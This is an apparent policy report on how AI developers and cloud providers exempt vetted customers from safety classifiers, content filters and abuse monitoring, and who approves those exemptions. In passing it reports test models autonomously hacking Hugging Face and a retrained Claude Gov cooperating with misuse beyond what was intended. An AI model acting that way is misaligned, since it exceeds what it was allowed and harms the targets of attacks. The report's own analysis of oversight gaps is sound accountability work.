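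To catch this kind of exemption, the developer would need to list every stream of requests on which a classifier is not running and match each one to a recorded approval with a named owner. Any stream without a match would be either a mistake or an unauthorized decision. The software could also enforce the approval requirement by running the classifiers on every request without a valid approval and by making approvals expire.

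Test messages are an easier check. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* suggests regularly sending requests that a safeguard ought to catch and treating the safeguard as broken if one gets through. One such message on the feedback platforms in May 2025 would have shown that the block was missing, and a search for its log entry would have shown that the record was missing too. But testing requires a complete inventory of traffic first, because someone has to know to test each platform. Anthropic had left the feedback platforms out of its February risk assessment, so a test plan based on that assessment would also have omitted them.

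Anthropic says it disclosed these failures partly to encourage other developers to look for the same gaps. In August 2026, The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. That could mean the others have no such gaps, have not looked for them, or have looked and kept the results private.

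## OpenAI's trusted access for cyber and biology

OpenAI runs one set of exemptions for computer security and another for biology. It publishes the application forms, contract terms and help pages for its exemptions, so outsiders can see more of the application process than they can at Anthropic. But in these documents, OpenAI doesn't name the person or team that approves applications.

### The cyber programme since February 2026

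OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for security work. Individuals could get fewer refusals by passing an automated identity check. Teams that wanted more permissive models could express interest in an invite-only programme, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026).

In April the company began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says the company wanted to avoid "arbitrarily deciding who gets access" and to rely on objective checks that it could automate over time instead of manual decisions.

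With an automated check, there is no reviewer who could earn a commission or be lobbied by an account manager on behalf of an important client, so the conflict of interest moves to the people who write the rules. But OpenAI didn't automate everything. It first offered GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, so people were presumably still choosing who got the loosest safeguards.

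OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives examples of what each access level allowed in May. When a user asked for a working attack on a published software flaw, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused or its filters flagged the chat. The same model with trusted access wrote the attack and tested it. It declined a request to run the attack against a live target, but GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared to do so and tried it on a local test system.

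Since August the programme, now part of a product line called Daybreak, has had two main tiers. At launch, Daybreak Blue removed the filters around OpenAI's general models for approved users, and Daybreak Red added models trained specially for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the models completed advanced requests, such as getting around a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% through Blue, because the model itself still refused most of them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. Red therefore accounts for nearly all the loosening on the most dangerous requests, though the test understates how much Blue helps an ordinary security team, because most defensive work is less extreme.

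OpenAI was more cautious with its next model, Astra. In July, models that OpenAI was testing had autonomously hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Astra was also the first model OpenAI planned to release that reached the "critical" cyber threshold in its own safety framework, meaning that under the right conditions it could find and exploit unknown flaws without human oversight. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that only a small group would get Astra's full cyber abilities at first, including the US government and companies already in the trusted access programme. OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

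OpenAI planned to extend those abilities through Blue once it was confident in the model. At the end of November, Blue users still had standard safeguards on Astra unless their organisation was approved for Red. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra required Red in every case. OpenAI could presumably have sold more of this access by then, so commercial pressure has not led to looser safeguards in every policy-level decision.

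OpenAI described these levels of access at the end of November 2026:

| Level | Who may get it | Main requirements | What it unlocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daybreak Blue | Adults applying as individuals, businesses, governments | Identity or business verification, and a defensive purpose | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models |
| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | Separate approval and single sign-on (one company-controlled login) | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, plus GPT-5.6-Cyber |
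| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations approved for this model | A further approval and, by default for API use, a list of permitted network addresses | OpenAI's newest specialised cyber model |

Individuals also need a paid plan and a physical security key. Some have access to Red "as an exception", although individuals cannot apply for it. OpenAI does not explain who makes these exceptions or on what grounds.

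Another exception covers business partners. Ordinary customers may use Daybreak only for internal work, but Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that companies such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike can build the models into security products and services for their own clients. One approval can reach many organisations, and the partner knows those clients better than OpenAI does. Partners also give OpenAI a sales channel, so it has more to gain from approving a partner than from approving a single internal security team.

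### Biology access and GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI's broader biology exemption, Trusted Access for Biology Research, covers its general models. According to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants must prove their identity and have a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. Permitted work ranges from vaccine development to "life-sciences diligence", which presumably includes the checks investors make before buying into a biotech firm. This test is closer to Anthropic's "legitimate business need" than to a test of public benefit.

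OpenAI set stricter access requirements for GPT-Rosalind, a model built for biology and drug discovery. In April 2026, it released the model as a research preview to qualified enterprise customers in the United States, with Amgen and Moderna among the first. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) requires "clear public benefit", good governance and secure, limited access. In June, OpenAI limited the next version to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners with strong security and governance, according to its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026).

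On 11 September OpenAI ended the preview and opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide. Its published prices took effect on 5 October. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the model's two current tiers. Rosalind Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing papers, analysing data and planning experiments, and runs the older Rosalind 5.5 model under stricter monitoring. Rosalind Research is for frontier biology and includes the newest version, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. A Discovery customer needs another review to move to Research.

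Published prices make OpenAI's financial stake in approvals easier to measure. During the preview, an approval brought the company feedback from scientists and a well-known institution to name at launch. Now an approved institution also becomes a paying user at a known rate, so a manager could estimate how much revenue OpenAI loses by refusing or delaying an application. There is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI does this. OpenAI announced the worldwide opening in the same notice as the prices, but by then it had five months of experience with preview customers, which is a reasonable basis for widening access.

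After OpenAI finishes its reviews, a verified owner or administrator at the customer has to accept the terms, acknowledge the pricing and authorise activation. It is sensible that the customer doesn't commit to the price until then, but a reviewer could still know how much the customer is likely to spend.

OpenAI earns little or no money from some biology access. Academic labs at US universities can apply for a plan with free seats, and a separate programme, Rosalind Biodefense, supports public-health teams. The academic plan excludes API access, so a university lab gets a more limited product than a drug company approved to use the API.

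### An enterprise application and the "OpenAI contact"

The enterprise form for the cyber programme begins with the organisation's identity and the person submitting the application. The next two sections cover the applicant's relationship with OpenAI and how the applicant intends to use the access.

OpenAI has an administrative reason to ask about an applicant's relationship with the company. According to the addendum attached to the form, a signed enterprise agreement governs the exemption for customers who have one, and OpenAI's standard terms or Amazon's version of them govern it for others. Staff also need to know which account to change. But the answer could show a reviewer that the applicant is already a large customer. OpenAI could prevent this by hiding that section of the form until the reviewer has decided, but it has not published whether it does.

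After the applicant submits the form, Persona, an outside verification service, emails them to confirm the business's identity. OpenAI then runs what its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* guide calls "internal eligibility and suitability checks". OpenAI decides on the exemption during these checks, which the guide does not describe further. It then tells the organisation whether it qualifies for Blue, Red or both.

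OpenAI's help pages refer customers to "your OpenAI contact" throughout this process. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* advised organisations whose accounts also served outside customers to work with this contact before applying. The contact is probably on the customer's account team. OpenAI's August troubleshooting page uses "account contact" and "account team" for the people who confirm that a customer's access is ready, and the November page uses "OpenAI contact" for much the same job.

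The contact is therefore commercial staff, but not necessarily a salesperson. Account teams at software companies usually include people who sell and people who help customers use what they have bought. OpenAI's *GTM Cyber Security Leader* (GTM means "go-to-market", or selling), a job advert for the head of cyber sales, mentions pre-sales, post-sales and customer success staff. A small customer's contact might have no sales target, while a bank's might be a senior account director.

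The contact's documented powers are modest. The contact can tell an organisation that already has Daybreak access that it does not need a new application. The contact may only be passing on an approver's answer, but if the contact decides this alone, commercial staff are deciding when a change to an exemption needs a new review.

OpenAI also tells organisations to send the account team a correction request if their eligibility looks wrong. The request should include any "timing constraints" and say whether the new set-up creates a billing or budget question. The same commercial staff therefore learn about the access problem, the customer's deadline and the money involved. They can probably speed up a correction, at least by passing it to the right person quickly.

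OpenAI does not say whether account managers can recommend new applicants. They are already involved at this stage, because OpenAI tells customers to raise any need for zero data retention with them during intake. An account manager who knew that a customer had a serious security team would presumably want to tell the reviewers. This could help the reviewers make a better decision, but it would also favour customers with account managers over those without.

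The published process does not give the contact the power to approve a new application. The evidence is consistent with the contact having some influence over the process but no formal vote.

### What a purchase does and doesn't buy

By June, OpenAI had stated on its help page that a purchase alone does not guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. The rule now covers all of Daybreak.

The written rule against automatic approval for buyers gives a reviewer something to cite when a colleague has promised too much. Without it, a salesperson could more easily write access into a deal, leaving the safety staff to either approve the access or break the contract.

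OpenAI has published no rule requiring reviewers to ignore a customer's commercial value, so a customer that spends more could still have a better chance of approval or get its application reviewed sooner.

Many applicants must also be paying customers, though paying doesn't guarantee access. An individual needs an eligible paid plan to join Blue, and an institution needs an Enterprise or Business agreement to request GPT-Rosalind by the standard route. OpenAI offers subsidised access to critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, according to its *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, but applying guarantees neither funding nor model access.

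One of OpenAI's published criteria could unintentionally favour big customers. Reviewers consider identity, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A company whose software protects millions of computers meets the last criterion well, and is also likely to be a valuable customer. The first participants OpenAI named, in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), included JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Cisco and CrowdStrike. These are sensible choices on security grounds, so the list can't show whether their spending also helped them get access.

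According to Forlini, OpenAI regards income from defensive cybersecurity as critical, and these sales are among the top priorities of Dali Rajic, who recently became chief revenue officer. The head of cyber sales will review deals in progress and forecast revenue. If a forecast assumes that a customer will get Red, refusing access means missing the forecast as well as disappointing the customer. The head of cyber sales will also advise on product priorities and packaging, and so could influence what each tier includes without reviewing any applications.

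### Which team probably approves

OpenAI's launch announcements and help pages don't identify the team that approves access. The preview form for GPT-Rosalind, *Request access*, identifies the reviewer only as "a member of our team". Job adverts offer better clues, but they describe what OpenAI wants from new staff and may not match how it makes decisions today.

Critical Harm Operations, a group within OpenAI's trust and safety staff, is the most likely approver of individual cyber applications. OpenAI's job advert *Program Manager, Critical Harm Operations* says the new manager may "help scale programs such as Trusted Access" and will push difficult cases to a decision. *Cyber Operations Lead, Critical Harm Operations*, another OpenAI advert, gives a different manager responsibility for "safe-access strategies", reviewer standards and escalation paths. This manager will lead outsourced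 staff as well as employees, but the advert covers abuse enforcement in general, so it doesn't show that contractors review exemption applications.

For biology, the Product Policy team seems to help write the criteria. OpenAI's job advert *Product Policy Biosecurity Policy Manager* includes work on how to vet applicants, judge whether an institution is legitimate, limit the scope of access and decide when to check a customer again. The manager will work with safety, legal, research and go-to-market teams, so sales and marketing staff have a way to influence policy-level decisions about biology, though it is unclear from the advert how much weight their views carry.

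A third group, Integrity, sets controls for unusually sensitive customers. OpenAI's *Product Manager, Sensitive Deployments* makes its new manager responsible for "readiness criteria" in settings such as government work and accounts with zero data retention. In Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*, Yunyun Wang, the life sciences product lead, said the limits on GPT-Rosalind were meant to get the most use from the model while reducing potential misuse.

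Together, the adverts suggest that policy and product staff write the criteria and trust and safety staff apply them. Separating approval from sales in this way would be a real protection against conflicts of interest. However, this division of roles is an inference, and a committee or an executive may decide the largest cases.

OpenAI's safety framework governs how capable a model is but not who gets to use it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*. The Safety Advisory Group, which reviews safeguards under that framework, has no published role in approving individual customers.

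All five advertised jobs, including the sales post, offer equity, so safety staff share in the company's overall growth. The programme manager in Critical Harm Operations may also receive a performance-related bonus, if eligible, but the advert does not link it to approvals. There is no sign that safety staff are paid for approving particular requests.

Their targets could still affect decisions. OpenAI expects the cyber operations lead to maintain reviewer productivity, meet time targets, and balance safety with a good user experience. Fast review isn't necessarily lenient, and OpenAI also measures the quality of decisions. But refusing an important customer probably takes longer than approving one, because the customer will ask why and someone may escalate the case.

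### Refusal rates, waiting times and appeals

OpenAI has not published approval or refusal rates for its cyber or biology programme. The figures it gave in April, thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, were the scale it was aiming for and don't show how many applicants it turned away.

OpenAI also does not promise a decision by any date. It says the identity check may be quick, but the total time depends on the wider review and account setup. Anthropic aims to answer cyber applicants within seven business days.

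Delay can harm defenders. Forlini reports that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond to the July attack, but the models refused, so the company turned to an open Chinese model. A company in that position can't wait a week for vetting. A fast route for emergencies would help, but attackers would also try to use it, and an approver under time pressure is less likely to notice a false story. Approving likely defenders before they need help avoids most of this problem.

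Appeal routes have improved slightly for individuals. In August, OpenAI said that its cyber verification "does not support retries or appeals". By November it allowed another attempt if the verification system offered one. Support staff still can't override a result or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI could let a second person review the case without revealing those checks to the applicant.

An organisation can ask its account team to confirm or correct its eligibility, while an individual can only contact Support. OpenAI does not call this an appeal, and the account team may have no power to change a refusal, but it can ask within the company on the customer's behalf. GPT-Rosalind applicants follow the instructions in their decision notice and can contact Support if those are unclear.

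Automation has also caused at least one error in the programme. OpenAI corrected a technical fault in its verification process, then removed Blue access from the affected individual accounts and invited their owners to reapply. Most likely, the system had approved people without checking them properly. OpenAI did not publish the number of accounts or how long they had access. Unlike a human reviewer's mistake, which affects one applicant, a faulty automatic check can affect everyone who passes through it. OpenAI did find the fault and withdraw the exemptions, and Blue's limited effect on the most dangerous requests probably reduced the risk.

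### Controls on customers and on approvers

OpenAI asks biology customers for safeguards against misuse by their own staff. The form for Trusted Access for Biology Research lists misconduct policies with reporting channels, such as an anonymous line for whistleblowers. It also lists regular access reviews, background checks where appropriate, and separation of duties for privileged roles, so that no single person controls every step of a sensitive process. The customer names someone to watch for insider threats and oversee use of the programme, and must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours.

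Applicants declare these controls by ticking boxes, and OpenAI may ask for documents to support their answers. The list is well chosen because an employer can notice a dishonest employee much more easily than a developer can.

OpenAI's programme pages describe no equivalent controls for its own approvers. They don't identify anyone who oversees exemptions, or mention a way for employees to report a colleague they think approved a customer recklessly. The company may well have both an overseer and a reporting channel. It has a stronger case for withholding individual reviewers' names, to protect them from bribes and threats, than for withholding the title of the executive in charge.

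Separation of duties would be the most useful of these controls at OpenAI. The person responsible for a customer's account would have no part in deciding whether the customer qualifies. OpenAI appears to mostly work this way, since its job adverts place sales and trust and safety in separate departments. The separation looks less complete in the help pages, where OpenAI tells customers to contact their account team about missing access or incorrect eligibility.

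A customer's insider could request a weapon directly, while OpenAI's approver only gives others access. But an approver's mistake can give a whole organisation access, so the case for having a second person check is at least as strong for the approver.

### Sole discretion and indemnity

Under the biology and cyber addenda, customers agree that OpenAI can take any action it considers necessary "in its sole discretion" to protect its services "or its business". It can suspend a customer without a refund, demand more documents or add new conditions.

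This broad power is useful for safety. If a customer's account suddenly starts producing attack code for an unknown target, OpenAI can cut it off before proving who is responsible, whereas requiring a hearing first would give an attacker more time. But the clause's reference to OpenAI's business also lets the company act for commercial reasons. A customer who suspected such a motive would find it hard to challenge, because the addenda provide no outside reviewer and do not require OpenAI to give reasons.

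The clause also allows OpenAI to act but does not require it to. If monitoring staff wanted to suspend a large customer and executives preferred to wait, the addendum would permit either choice. The people at risk from the customer's work would have no say under the contract because they are not parties to it.

The indemnity makes customers cover OpenAI's costs when outsiders bring claims over misuse, so a customer pays for consequences that OpenAI's approval helped make possible. Suppose someone steals an approved firm's access key and uses it to attack a hospital, and the hospital sues OpenAI. The cyber addendum makes the firm responsible for everything done with its credentials, so OpenAI could ask the firm to pay the damages and legal fees, and the usual limits on the firm's liability would not apply.

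If the firm's staff had instead tested the hospital's systems with permission, stayed within the terms and crashed the systems by accident, the indemnity would not cover the claim. OpenAI would keep any liability that the law and its ordinary contract left it with. It therefore has some financial reason to ask whether an approved use is safe, as well as whether the customer is honest.

The biology addendum contains a similar indemnity but omits the sentence that lifts the customer's liability limits. How much this matters is arguable, because the indemnity overrides conflicting terms in the main agreement anyway. It would hardly matter in the worst cases, because the damage could exceed what the customer can pay. A large bank might be able to pay for a serious network attack, but a small security firm probably couldn't, and no biotech company could pay for an epidemic. If OpenAI's lawyers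 treat the indemnity as a reason to approve access, they will overestimate the company's protection most where the potential harm is greatest.

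## Filter settings at Microsoft and Google that depend on customer status

Microsoft and Google, which rent out AI models through their cloud services, make commercial status a written condition of some exemptions. A customer with an account manager, a monthly invoice or a separately signed contract can get filter settings that other customers can't. OpenAI, by contrast, tells cyber customers that a purchase alone does not guarantee access.

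Most of these settings control general content filters for material such as hate speech, harassment and sexual content. Less is at stake when a customer turns one off than when Anthropic or OpenAI lifts biological or cyber classifiers for vetted users. Google's filter for "dangerous content" comes closest to those classifiers, because it covers text that promotes or enables access to harmful goods and activities. But according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, the filters don't directly influence the model's behaviour, so a model trained to refuse a request for a bomb recipe should still refuse with the filter off.

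Microsoft and Google also let some customers reduce abuse monitoring, which logs suspicious prompts for people to read. This exemption is more serious than a change to filter settings because monitoring is the last check on misuse.

### Microsoft's managed customers

Any customer of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, can adjust how severe content must be before a filter blocks it. Customers must apply to turn the filters partly or fully off, or to change the abuse monitoring. In June 2026 Microsoft accepted these applications only if the customer or partner had a Microsoft account team or belonged to an "eligible program", and it probably still does.

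A version of this rule existed by September 2023, when a Microsoft employee answered a customer's forum question about it. The employee explained that managed customers are those on the company's Managed Account List and should have an account team. The employee believed that Microsoft limited the exemption to them because changing the filters increases the risk of misuse. In November 2024, Microsoft still offered modified filters and monitoring only to managed customers and partners, and only for certain uses, according to its *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*. Microsoft seems to have added the "eligible program" route after July 2025, when it still restricted all its limited-access services to customers it managed. Its June 2026 rule does not name the eligible programs, so it is hard to tell how many smaller customers they let in.

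One customer's experience suggests that reviewers check status before anything else. In *Managed customers*, Hussein (2025) described applying to have the filters removed because the service took an average of 50 seconds to begin an answer. Hussein's company belonged to Microsoft's programme for startups and believed it had a customer manager. The rejection was one word, "Unmanaged", and neither the manager nor the support staff could help. The reply gave no sign that anyone had considered Hussein's reason for applying, although Microsoft may have been right to refuse, since slow answers are a weak reason to remove a safeguard.

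Unmanaged customers become eligible to apply through Microsoft's sales team. In June 2025, a Microsoft forum moderator told an applicant to contact the sales team to become a managed customer (Mohanty, 2025, *Regarding the review status of the Azure OpenAI opt-out application*). Sales staff therefore influence who can apply, but a separate group, which Microsoft staff call the gating team, appears to approve the requests based on the intended use.

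Customers who apply to change the monitoring usually don't want Microsoft's staff reading their prompts. In July 2025 Microsoft warned that without human review its detection of abuse "may be less accurate", but it still notified customers of possible abuse it detected. Notifying the customer works well if the culprit is a rogue employee or someone with a stolen key, but badly if it is the customer. Microsoft has since added that some advanced models may have stricter criteria for turning monitoring off.

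### Google's blocking and logging rules

On Google's cloud AI platform, customers choose how readily the filters block hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. A setting called BLOCK_NONE stops the blocking but still returns a score for each kind of harm, so customers can apply their own rules. At one time, access to this setting depended on commercial status. According to an error message quoted in *Trying to understand purpose and safeguards around safety settings*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a customer could get it either by joining an allowlist (a list of approved accounts) through its Google account team or by switching to monthly invoiced billing.

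That message probably predates Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, because customers have had little reason to ask for BLOCK_NONE since then. From that model onward, Google's default setting is OFF, which stops the blocking and returns no safety scores. Google still describes BLOCK_NONE as restricted and unavailable to some users, but doesn't mention invoices. Any customer can therefore run a recent model without blocking, but may need permission to do so and still receive safety scores.

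No customer can switch off Google's filters for child sexual abuse material and personally identifiable information. Microsoft's June 2026 rule has no equivalent list of filters that always stay on.

Google's logging rule still depends on the customer's contract. When an automated classifier flags suspicious activity, Google may store the customer's prompts for up to 90 days, and authorised employees may read them. In September 2025 Google Cloud exempted customers with invoiced billing accounts from this logging, and others could request an exception. By August 2026 it exempted customers with a Cloud Master Agreement, a contract separate from the standard online terms, and still offered everyone else a request form. In late November 2026, Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* still included the automatic exemption but no longer included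 the form. If Google has withdrawn the form, a small clinic on the standard terms can no longer request the exemption that a hospital chain with a Cloud Master Agreement gets automatically.

### Accountability or the cost of refusal

A decent safety argument supports these rules. A company with an account team or a monthly invoice has usually given its supplier a legal name, an address and a contact person. It also has a business relationship to lose and assets that a court could reach. A new customer who signed up with a credit card may have none of these, and Microsoft would have to investigate that customer from scratch.

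The same rules also suit a company that doesn't want to upset its best customers. A managed customer is usually worth more than an unmanaged one, and refusing it may put a renewal at risk. A status rule turns away the customers whose refusal would lose the company the least revenue, so almost every refusal left to the approver could lose it money. The rule may therefore worsen the approver's conflict of interest even if it makes the applicants safer on average.

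The safety argument for Microsoft's filter settings is plausible but incomplete. If Microsoft were concerned only about identity, it could let unmanaged customers prove who they are in another way, as OpenAI does with individuals. Microsoft may simply find it too expensive to vet small customers, which would be neither a safety motive nor favouritism.

Google's old billing rule is harder to defend as vetting. A customer that switched to invoices could apparently get BLOCK_NONE without explaining why it wanted it, so whoever approved the billing change in effect approved the exemption. That person was presumably checking whether the customer would pay. Google later turned blocking off for everyone, which suggests it had come to see these filters more as product settings than as protection against serious misuse. If so, the loose rule did little harm.

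Accountability is a poor justification for the logging exemption. Google can identify from a signed contract whom to hold responsible, but it also needs evidence of what the customer did, and the exemption leaves it with less. The exemption more likely exists because banks, law firms and hospitals have duties of confidentiality and enough bargaining power to insist on them. Their need is legitimate, but smaller organizations can have the same need.

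Refusal rates for managed customers would help separate the two motives. If Microsoft often refused them exemptions, the status rule would look like a first check on identity. If it almost never did, being on the account team's list would effectively be enough to get an exemption.

### Vetted access to Google DeepMind's cyber and biology models

Fairwind is Google's nearest equivalent to the trusted access programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI. Flynn (2026) announced it on 2 September in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. It began with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and fixing software flaws, and had more than 650 partners at launch. Google gave priority to governments, critical infrastructure operators and companies whose software many others rely on.

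A month later, Google used Fairwind to release a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, to a select group of defenders, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. Zorz (2026) reported in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that these users got the model without cyber guardrails, while developers, businesses and consumers had to wait. Unlike the filter settings, this release exempts users from safeguards against serious misuse.

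Google's conditions are also stricter. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on each organisation's security history and record of ethical operations. Partners may use the models only for defence and academic research, which can include analysing malware and simulating authorised attacks. They must give access only to their internal security teams, track how employees use the models, and not share or resell access. The ban on resale is stricter than OpenAI's terms for its business partners.

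Applicants start by contacting their Google Cloud account team, and Google directs organisations that aren't yet customers to its guide for new customers. Commercial staff therefore handle the first contact here as well. Google DeepMind doesn't name the approver or an appeal route, and it promises a response only to "eligible partners who meet our criteria", so a refused applicant may hear nothing.

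Google's monitoring also depends on the customer's commercial status. For the model version Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), Google Cloud may keep prompts and answers in the customer's cloud environment for up to 30 days and analyse usage patterns automatically. If the customer has a Cloud Master Agreement, Google may not have a person read those logs by default. In Anthropic's cyber programme, people review automated flags by default. Google's arrangement protects defenders' secrets, such as flaws they haven't yet fixed. But automated analysis has to distinguish authorised attacks from unauthorised ones, and the two can look identical without knowledge of the target. Google relies heavily on the background check and on the partner's supervision of its staff.

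Google publishes less about biology. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, both owned by Google's parent company, said in *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) that they were giving "trusted researchers" access to DeepMind's latest systems to help design vaccines and other countermeasures. They did not explain what makes a researcher trusted or who decides. Google treats this access as a "low-risk" restricted release rather than a public deployment, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026).

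That label can affect testing under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version dated 17 April 2026), the company's rules for severe risks. Google normally assesses a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before first releasing it outside the company. It may skip this assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, if an "appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. Google can then rely on its choice of recipients in place of some testing, which makes it more important to know who chooses them. There is no sign that Google has used this provision to avoid testing its biology models. Helen King, DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, told Axios in July that no model had reached a critical capability level, and cited evaluations that Google runs throughout development.

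The framework does not identify the governance function. Google (2026) said that DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, King and Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, co-chair an internal review group called the Responsibility and Safety Council. Either body could plausibly set the terms for a restricted release, but neither has a published role in approving individual customers. Fairwind alone has more than 650 partners, so a senior committee probably leaves most of those decisions to someone else.

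In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, criticised the same lack of clarity and called on Google DeepMind to establish clear decision-making authority, an executive risk officer and an independent audit. The criticism concerns the company's safety governance in general, but an outsider trying to trace a Fairwind approval faces the same problem.

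### Models sold through another company's cloud

When one company sells another's model, either could plausibly decide on exemptions. OpenAI's cyber programme is available to customers of Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, and OpenAI appears to decide which of them are approved. The addendum to OpenAI's application form covers customers who buy under Amazon's version of its terms, which would make little sense if Amazon approved them separately. Amazon could presumably still refuse to serve a customer that OpenAI had approved.

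Anthropic's models on Google Cloud follow a similar pattern. In August 2026 Google Cloud did not support Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, but by late November it was directing customers to enrol. A customer that wants zero data retention for one of the most capable Anthropic or OpenAI models contacts its Google account team, but the request "requires provider approval", meaning approval from the model's developer. Google's sales staff can pass on the request and perhaps argue for it, but they can't grant it.

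Microsoft, by contrast, sells OpenAI's models on Azure as its own service and decides which customers can have the general filters or abuse monitoring changed. OpenAI has no role in the application process that Microsoft publishes. An organisation seeking exemptions for an OpenAI model could therefore face one company's criteria on Amazon's cloud and another company's on Microsoft's, although the two exemptions cover different safeguards.

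An advantage of leaving the decision to the developer is that the approver works for a different employer from the cloud company's account manager, who may know the customer best and have a sale at stake. This is a stronger separation than one between two departments, though the developer still earns money from the model's use. But the approver may know less about the customer than the cloud company, which is more likely to have seen information useful in vetting, such as a sudden change in billing details or a history of suspended accounts.

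The cloud provider and the model's developer may also both be responsible for monitoring. Google Cloud logs all prompts and answers for up to 30 days for the Anthropic and OpenAI models it classes as advanced, unless the developer has approved an exemption. Google and the developer both run automated tools on the logs, and Google's employees can question or suspend a customer. Anthropic also requires customers using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Google Cloud to share their prompts and answers with it, so it can check on customers it approved but doesn't bill. Two sets of reviewers are better than one if each acts on what it finds, but each may assume the other is handling a suspicious account, as Anthropic's own teams may have done with its contractor platforms.

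## Governments as customers and as gatekeepers

A government can do the vetting that a developer or cloud company would otherwise have to do. On classified US networks, Anthropic leaves nearly all of that vetting to the government.

### Claude Gov and what a security clearance tests

Claude Gov is a version of Claude that US national security agencies use through Amazon's cloud services for Secret and Top Secret work. In February 2026 Anthropic said it was willing to serve models there "without classifier guards required" to as many authorised users as it had capacity for. It noted that millions of people hold a US Secret or Top Secret clearance. The number who can use Claude Gov is smaller, because users also need access to the classified networks, but Anthropic hasn't published it.

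Anthropic limits exemptions at its large private customers to employees who need them, but it describes no such requirement for Claude Gov. In effect, whichever official grants a user's clearance and network account also approves that user's exemption, and that official probably wasn't considering biology or AI.

A security clearance is a judgement that the state can trust someone with its secrets. Investigators look into the person's history, and officials weigh the results against thirteen federal guidelines, which cover matters such as foreign influence, debt, drug use, criminal conduct, past handling of protected information and misuse of computer systems. Checks continue after officials grant the clearance. Anthropic would struggle to learn this much about a private customer's staff.

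A security clearance doesn't establish whether someone has a reason to ask about pathogens or would recognise a dangerous answer. A logistics officer's clearance gives access to the same product as a biodefence scientist's. For classified documents, the government also applies a "need to know" rule, which limits cleared staff to what their work requires. An agency could apply the same rule to an unblocked model, but Anthropic doesn't say that any agency does. The clearance process also assesses the individual, not the institution, so a loyal official who carries out harmful orders would pass.

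Government vetting can also miss a dangerous insider. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial.

The isolated networks protect against outsiders. A thief can't use a stolen access key from an ordinary computer, and users must work in places that meet the government's security standards. But isolation probably also limits what Anthropic can see. The government is more likely than Anthropic to hold the records of these conversations, and Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone searches them for signs of weapons work.

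Anthropic also retrained the version of Claude Gov it tested, which is based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, to refuse less in classified settings. In tests, the model cooperated significantly more often with tasks that would normally count as misuse, in some cases beyond what Anthropic had intended. Anthropic reported this in its chapter on sabotage by AI models and judged it not highly relevant to that risk. It matters more for the exemption, because the exemption already removes the classifier. Anthropic's description of the exemption doesn't mention the retraining, and it is unclear whether the extra cooperation extended to biology.

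The US government already employs weapons scientists, so Claude Gov probably adds little to what the state can do, but it could add much more to what one cleared employee can do alone.

### What the Pentagon did when Anthropic refused

Until early 2026, Anthropic provided the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). In contract talks, Anthropic held out for two limits on how the military could use Claude. It said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that it supported all lawful national security uses except mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

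On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk and that military contractors could no longer do business with it. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) describes the court rulings that followed. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation and the ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic, partly because they violated the company's constitutional rights. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation under a different law, so the Pentagon may keep removing Anthropic's products from its systems.

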